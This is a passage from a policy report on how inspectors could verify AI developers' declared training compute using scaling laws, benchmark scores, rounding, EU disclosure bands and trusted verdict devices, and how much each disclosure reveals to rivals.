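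A single number may help the best-equipped rivals the most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that even a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough compute, data and engineers to apply it, and a rival with only a hint that a recipe exists needs even more. But large competitors probably already have the best outside estimates, so they would learn less from the number.

A verified efficiency lead would mainly help a state with a strong intelligence service decide which company to target, because such a state could try to steal the recipe itself. RAND's top class of adversary can put 1,000 people and up to $1 billion into one operation. RAND's experts were most worried about leaks through people, which no rule about published numbers would prevent.

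A rival can also draw the wrong conclusion from the numbers. One that estimated GPT-5's training compute from its scores would have overestimated it, and might have bought more chips than it needed to match the model. A verified value could also ease competitive pressure if it showed that a competitor was less far ahead than feared. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can trust that others are doing the same.

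### Checking declared compute against performance

An inspector can use the same inferences to catch false declarations. If a developer declares 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but its model performs like models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the inspector has a reason to look further. Epoch AI already uses scores similarly to choose which closed models to examine for training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP.

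Benchmark scores provide only a weak check on declared compute because honest developers differ so much in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap on MMLU-Pro between the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency. If efficiency is log-normally distributed, that gap implies a standard deviation of a factor of about 4.3. The next table shows how often an inspector would flag a developer given this spread, depending on how far the estimated compute has to exceed the declared compute.

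| True compute relative to declared | Flagged if the estimate is over 10 times the declaration | Flagged if it is over 30 times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (honest) | 6% | 1% |
| 3 times | 20% | 6% |
| 10 times | 50% | 22% |
| 30 times | 78% | 50% |
| 100 times | 94% | 80% |

With the tenfold limit, the inspector would miss half of the developers that hid nine tenths of their compute. If 2 out of 100 developers did this, the inspector would flag about six or seven, only one of whom would have lied. These flags could help decide whom to inspect more closely, but they could not support a penalty. The check would be even weaker on MATH Level 5, where efficiency varied more.

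Several declared values are harder to falsify than one because they have to be consistent with each other. If a developer understates the training compute of a dense model, it also has to understate the parameters or the tokens, since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. The committed weights would expose a false parameter count, so the developer would have to understate the tokens. The inspector could estimate the token count from the verified loss, but a borrowed scaling law would again be too inaccurate.

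The check becomes much stronger if the inspector can fit a scaling law to the developer's own smaller runs. It would then also help catch a developer who hides a forbidden run by overstating the compute used for a permitted one, so that the total matches the readings from the power meters that Baker and colleagues propose. Suppose a developer declares 5 × 10²³ FLOP for a run that took 3 × 10²³ and secretly uses the difference. With the published constants, a compute-optimal run of the declared size would reach a loss of about 1.936, and the real run would reach 1.956. A private law as accurate as Marin's forecast, with an error of 0.2% or about 0.004 nats, would reveal the gap. A benchmark score would not, because a 1.7-fold difference in compute is far too small to stand out from ordinary differences in efficiency.

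A developer could still spoil the comparison by deliberately making its small runs inefficient. The fitted law would then predict a higher loss for every budget, and a run that used less compute than declared would look normal. Inspectors could reduce this risk by rerunning parts of the small runs with better settings, if they knew which settings were better. Baker and colleagues list a related open research question, which is how to detect code and data designed to fool an inspector who repeats only part of a run.

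The inspector's best check depends on the developer's private scaling law, which is also one of the most useful things a competitor could obtain. The check could expose the law to competitors only if the data leave the inspection. A neutral cluster like the one in Shavit's scheme could fit the law, compare the declared compute with the verified loss, and report only whether they are consistent.

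## How rounding, ranges and relative units limit the estimates

A cluster that reports only "consistent" or "inconsistent" releases about as little information as possible. Most schemes and disclosure rules would release more, but an inspector could still obscure a number before releasing it by rounding it, giving a range or using relative units. Some of these measures protect a developer much less than one might expect. For example, rounding a loss to two decimals barely affects a rival's compute estimate.

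The scaling laws, reporting forms and score curves used below are published. The ranges were calculated from them for this report, and nobody has tested them on a hidden run.

### Rounding a loss

If an inspector rounds Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.937 to 1.94, an outsider knows that the true value is between 1.935 and 1.945. Putting both ends into the least-compute formula gives the range of compute consistent with the rounded loss. The next table shows this range for the constants printed by Hoffmann and colleagues and for the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

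| Released loss | Compute, printed constants (FLOP) | Width of range | Compute, refit (FLOP) | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.937 | 4.8–4.9 × 10²³ | 1.03 times | 2.6–2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 times |
| 1.94 | 4.0–5.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 times | 1.8–2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 | 3.5 × 10²³ to 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 24 times | 1.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2,500 times |
| 2 | Above 2 × 10²⁰ | No upper limit | Above 1.5 × 10²⁰ | No upper limit |

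With the loss rounded to two decimals, the two scaling laws still give ranges that don't overlap. The rounding matters little to a rival who borrows a scaling law, because choosing the wrong law causes a much larger error. With one decimal, the range becomes wide enough to matter. It is much wider under the refit because 1.85, the lowest loss that rounds to 1.9, is only 0.03 above the refit's irreducible loss.

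Knowing a model's size doesn't help an outsider much if the reported loss is coarsely rounded. With the printed constants of the Chinchilla scaling law and Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, a loss rounded to 1.94 leaves a 1.24-fold range of possible training tokens, while a loss rounded to 1.9 leaves a range of about 20-fold. The same ranges apply to compute, which is proportional to tokens when the model's size is fixed.

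Rounding to the same number of decimals hides the compute of large runs better than that of small ones. The billion-parameter example run has a loss of 2.58, which rounds to 2.6 and leaves a compute range of only about a factor of two. The range also depends on where the loss falls within the rounding step. If the inspector reported "1.937, give or take 0.05", the range under the printed constants would be a factor of 14 instead of 24, because rounding down to 1.9 moves the window towards lower losses, where each further improvement takes more compute.

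An inspector could instead choose loss bands that each cover about a tenfold range of compute, such as 1.90 to 1.99 under the printed constants. The width of each band would depend on which scaling law the inspector used.

Rounding also makes estimates of efficiency less precise. In the earlier example of a loss of 1.90 reached with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the developer's compute multiplier was 2.8 under the printed constants. If the inspector releases the exact compute and a loss of "1.90", the multiplier is between 2.4 and 3.3. If the inspector rounds the loss to "1.9" instead, the multiplier could be from 0.7 to 16, so a rival couldn't tell whether the developer was ahead of DeepMind's 2022 methods.

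### Rounding a series

Rounding to two decimals does much more to conceal training compute when the estimate depends on a series of losses than when it depends on a single loss. The three runs used earlier to fit a private scaling law had losses of 2.139, 2.005 and 1.911 at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. With these three-decimal values, a later loss of exactly 1.80 implies between 7 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, allowing for the rounding. If the inspector had released 2.14, 2.00 and 1.91, the same loss could imply as little as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and some curves that fit the rounded values could never reach 1.80. Small rounding errors change the estimate this much because a private law depends on small differences between losses.

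Publishing a rounded loss frequently can reveal precise values. Suppose an inspector publishes the loss to one decimal place at every checkpoint of a run. When the published figure drops from 2.0 to 1.9, an outsider knows the true loss was very close to 1.95 at that checkpoint. If the outsider also knows the token count there, they have a precise point on the developer's loss curve.

Coarse rounding also weakens the inspector's own checks. In the earlier example, a developer declared 5 × 10²³ FLOP for a run but used only 3 × 10²³, and the loss was about 1.956 instead of the expected 1.936. Rounding to two decimals preserves that gap. With one decimal, the losses become 2.0 and 1.9, but only because they happen to fall on opposite sides of 1.95, so detection would depend on luck. The inspector should compare the exact values inside the trusted cluster and round only what leaves it.

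### Bands on the EU form

Under the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, national authorities can request the same parameter-count bands that companies building on a model receive. The band from 500 million to 5 billion parameters covers a factor of ten, the band from 500 billion to 1 trillion covers a factor of two, and the highest band has no upper limit.

National authorities can also request several other values, and some of them are much more precise than the parameter band. If Meta filled in the form for Llama 3.1 405B, an authority would see roughly the following:

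| Item | Underlying value | Value on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ |
| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | About 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Energy used in training | About 43,000 MWh | 4.3 × 10⁴ MWh |

The last two underlying values, which are not Meta's, assume 2 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, and 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 chip over Meta's 30.8 million GPU-hours. The power figure includes the chip's share of the server and cooling.

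The parameter band and the order of magnitude for training compute would protect Meta quite well if they were the only values. But the form asks for inference compute to two significant figures, and its suggested task is generating 100,000 tokens. An authority could use this to recover the hidden values:

1. Divide 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by 100,000 tokens, which gives 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.
2. Divide by 2, which gives 405 billion parameters.
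3. Multiply by 6 and by the token count. The rounded figure of 2 × 10¹³ could mean 15 to 25 trillion tokens, so the training compute is between 3.6 × 10²⁵ and 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The energy figure gives a similar estimate. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 30 to 50% of peak speed, 43,000 MWh implies 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Either figure lets the authority narrow the range of possible compute from a factor of ten to a factor of about 1.7.

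This calculation will not work for every model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the second step gives only the active parameters. A developer might also measure inference compute from chip time instead of counting operations, which would make the model look larger, although the form requires developers to describe their method. Dataset size differs from the number of tokens processed if the model trained on some text more than once. National authorities must keep the form confidential and can request an item only if they need it for their work, so the bands mainly protect developers against their own customers, who don't receive the inference or energy figures.

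The order of magnitude is ambiguous because the form gives 10²⁴ as an example but no rounding rule. A developer that drops the coefficient would report 3.8 × 10²⁵ as 10²⁵, while one that rounds to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale would report 10²⁶. If the authority doesn't know which convention the developer used, a reported 10²⁵ could mean anything from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The token bands disclosed to the public are much wider. Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), says that the public summary conveys the extent of the training without revealing trade secrets. That seems right for text. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives anything from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 100-million-fold range.

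### Above or below a limit

A report that a model's training compute is above or below a threshold gives one end of a range. How much this narrows the estimate depends on where the threshold is relative to the largest runs. The largest known run in mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If no unknown run was larger, "above 10²⁶" would leave a fivefold range, and "above 10²⁵" a fiftyfold range. "Below 10²⁶" has no obvious lower limit.

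How much a compute limit narrows an estimate also depends on how many models fall on each side of it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only one above 10²⁶ when xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Knowing then that a model exceeded the higher limit would have narrowed the known candidates to one, whereas the lower limit would have narrowed them little.

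Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one), and over 200 by 2030. If so, the 10²⁶ threshold will become less informative each year. But the projection extrapolates past growth in investment, and Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that the number may be growing more slowly.

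According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a model that generates language, images or video probably counts as general-purpose under the EU's guidelines if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. The law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model known to be below the upper threshold therefore probably took between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredfold range. Even this much information may be sensitive, because the Commission must respect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

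A benchmark score can narrow the range. Suppose a model in this hundredfold band scores 31% on GPQA Diamond, which corresponds to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Denain's trend. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. The overlap with the band is 3.2 × 10²³ to 10²⁵, a factor of about 32.

A higher score would reveal more about efficiency than about compute. At 50%, the trend implies 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twelve times the upper limit of the band, so the developer must be at least twelve times as efficient as the trend. A rival would still learn little about the developer's lead over current competitors, because Llama 3.1 70B was already about thirteen times as efficient by the same measure.

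Knowing a model's parameter band can narrow an estimate based on its benchmark score. A score of 56% on the revised version of Li's factual-recall test implies about 100 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from roughly 31 to 320 billion. If the model is also known to be in the EU's band for 100 to 500 billion, the range narrows to 100 to 320 billion. Either value alone would leave a range spanning at least a factor of five.

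A one-sided limit can tell a well-informed outsider much more. After Anthropic's statement, Vladimir Nesov halved his chip estimate for the Opus 4 series.

If a device announces the moment a training run crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, the timing can reveal the run's total compute. For example, a run that proceeds at a steady speed, crosses the limit on day 40 and ends on day 100 uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. An inspector can prevent this inference by announcing the result on a fixed date after training ends.

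### Relative units

Stating compute as a share of an agreed limit doesn't hide it from anyone who knows the limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the inspector reports that a run used 38% of it, the run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Parties to an agreement have to know its limit to follow it, and the limits in EU and Californian law are public.

A relative unit hides training compute only if the unit's absolute value is secret. The figure in OpenAI's GPT-4 report sets GPT-4's own compute to 1, so it is consistent with any absolute total. But an absolute value for any one model in the figure would be enough to calculate the others. If GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the smaller models used to fit the loss curve each used at most 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, although Epoch AI's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction.

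Keeping the unit of compute secret doesn't hide the ratios between measurements. If an inspector measures two developers' compute in the same undisclosed unit, a rival can still work out which developer is more efficient and by how much, which may be the most valuable thing it could learn. Giving each developer its own unit would prevent this comparison, but a series of measurements from one developer would still show how quickly its loss falls with compute.

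Loss can also be reported relative to another model's, for example "0.02 nats below Llama 3.1 405B". On a public text, anyone can run Llama and convert the difference to an absolute loss. Even on a private text, the difference gives some information about scale. If Llama's loss followed the published formulas, a loss 0.02 lower would take about 3 times as much compute under the printed constants and 5.6 times under the refit, when comparing least-compute runs. This estimate also assumes that the two models were trained with similar methods.

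### The choice of test

An outsider can estimate compute from a public benchmark score because many models of known compute have taken the same test. A private test offers no such comparison. A score of 62% on an undisclosed set of questions could come from a small model on an easy test or a large model on a hard one. The same limit applies to OpenAI's pretraining losses on its own code.

This protection disappears if the inspector also publishes the scores of open models on the private test, perhaps to help readers interpret the result. Two models of known compute are enough to fit a straight line of score against the logarithm of compute, and three are enough to fit the three-constant loss curve used earlier. Differences in efficiency between those models and the hidden one would still affect the estimates.

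A test that the parties agree on together can hide a developer's training compute from the public, but not from the other parties. If two countries both hold the questions, each can run its own models on them. Because each knows exactly how much compute its models took, it could build a better curve of score against compute than any outsider could. The inspector could instead keep the questions in a neutral cluster where neither country can see them, but then neither could check that the questions were fair. Both countries could check for fairness if they approved a large pool of questions and the test were a random sample from it, though each could still use the pool to calibrate its curve.

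A benchmark score can indicate model size or training compute, depending on what the test covers. On the revised factual test, ten points correspond to a factor of 4.3 in total parameters, and the fitted line is usually accurate to within a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Rounding a factual score to the nearest point changes the size estimate by at most about 8%, which is small compared with the line's error. A score reported only as "50 to 60%" leaves a range of about 13 to 570 billion parameters once that error is included. On a reasoning test such as GPQA Diamond, a ten-point band corresponds to a factor of 6.8 in training compute, but differences in post-training already add much more uncertainty than that.

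An inspector can publish a fairly exact reasoning score without revealing much about the model's size. A test of dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for making a pathogen, may work like a factual-recall test, whose score reveals more about size. To keep the size private, the inspector would do better to release only whether that score was above the agreed limit.

### Rules that work with a verdict

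Checking a single training run against a compute cap requires only a yes-or-no answer. Baker and colleagues give "fewer than X operations" and a score below Y on a risk evaluation as examples of rules that inspectors might verify. Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting also produces a yes-or-no answer. Many laws and proposals work similarly. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists measures from the EU, California, New York, Michigan and the US export-control agency that base requirements on development cost or compute. To apply them, an authority must determine whether a model is above or below the threshold.

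The calculation behind the verdict still needs exact totals. If a cap covers all of a developer's runs together, and the inspector knows only that each of ten runs used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, their sum could be nearly 10²⁶. A trusted device would have to add the exact totals and compare the sum with the cap.

An inspector can also check a capability limit from a pass-or-fail result alone, if the test is long enough. GPQA Diamond is short, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a model with a true ability of 53% would score below a 50% limit, and pass, about one time in five. An inspector who saw only "passed" could not distinguish this from a comfortable pass. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, and the model would pass fewer than one time in 200. Alternatively, the device could report "close to the limit" as a third result and trigger a second test.

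Reporting compute in bands doesn't work for enforcing a limit on the pace of development. Suppose a rule lets a developer's largest run grow no more than threefold a year, and inspectors report compute to its order of magnitude. A developer could go from 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a tenfold increase, and stay in the same band. Another could go from 9.9 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, an increase of 1%, and move up a band. Two significant figures would be precise enough for this rule but would also reveal the total.

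An inspector can enforce a limit on how fast compute grows without seeing exact totals if a trusted device stores last year's exact total and reports only whether this year's is more than three times as large. After three annual passes, an outsider knows that compute has grown at most 27-fold, but not the exact growth or the starting point. The device would have to remain trustworthy, and its records secure, for years. If the parties can't agree on such a device, the inspector has to hold the exact numbers.

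Limiting the pace of capability growth is harder because scores must stay comparable over time. A test becomes useless for this once models approach its maximum score or developers train on its questions. When the inspector replaces the test, the device would have to run an older model on both tests to link their scales, so it would need to keep that model's weights as well as its score.

People also need numbers to write or revise the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a technical limit doesn't establish whether the limit addresses the underlying risk, which requires separate analysis. Epoch AI argues that regulators would have to raise a fixed compute threshold over time or deal with a growing number of models above it. Regulators could make that choice using a count of the models in each band, without individual totals. In the top band, where only two or three developers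 may be active, even a count could identify them.

Setting a penalty by the size of the violation also requires the developer's actual compute total, because a failed verdict is the same whether the developer exceeded a compute cap by 1% or tenfold. The parties could agree in advance that a failed verdict entitles the inspector to that total. Compliant developers could then keep their totals confidential.
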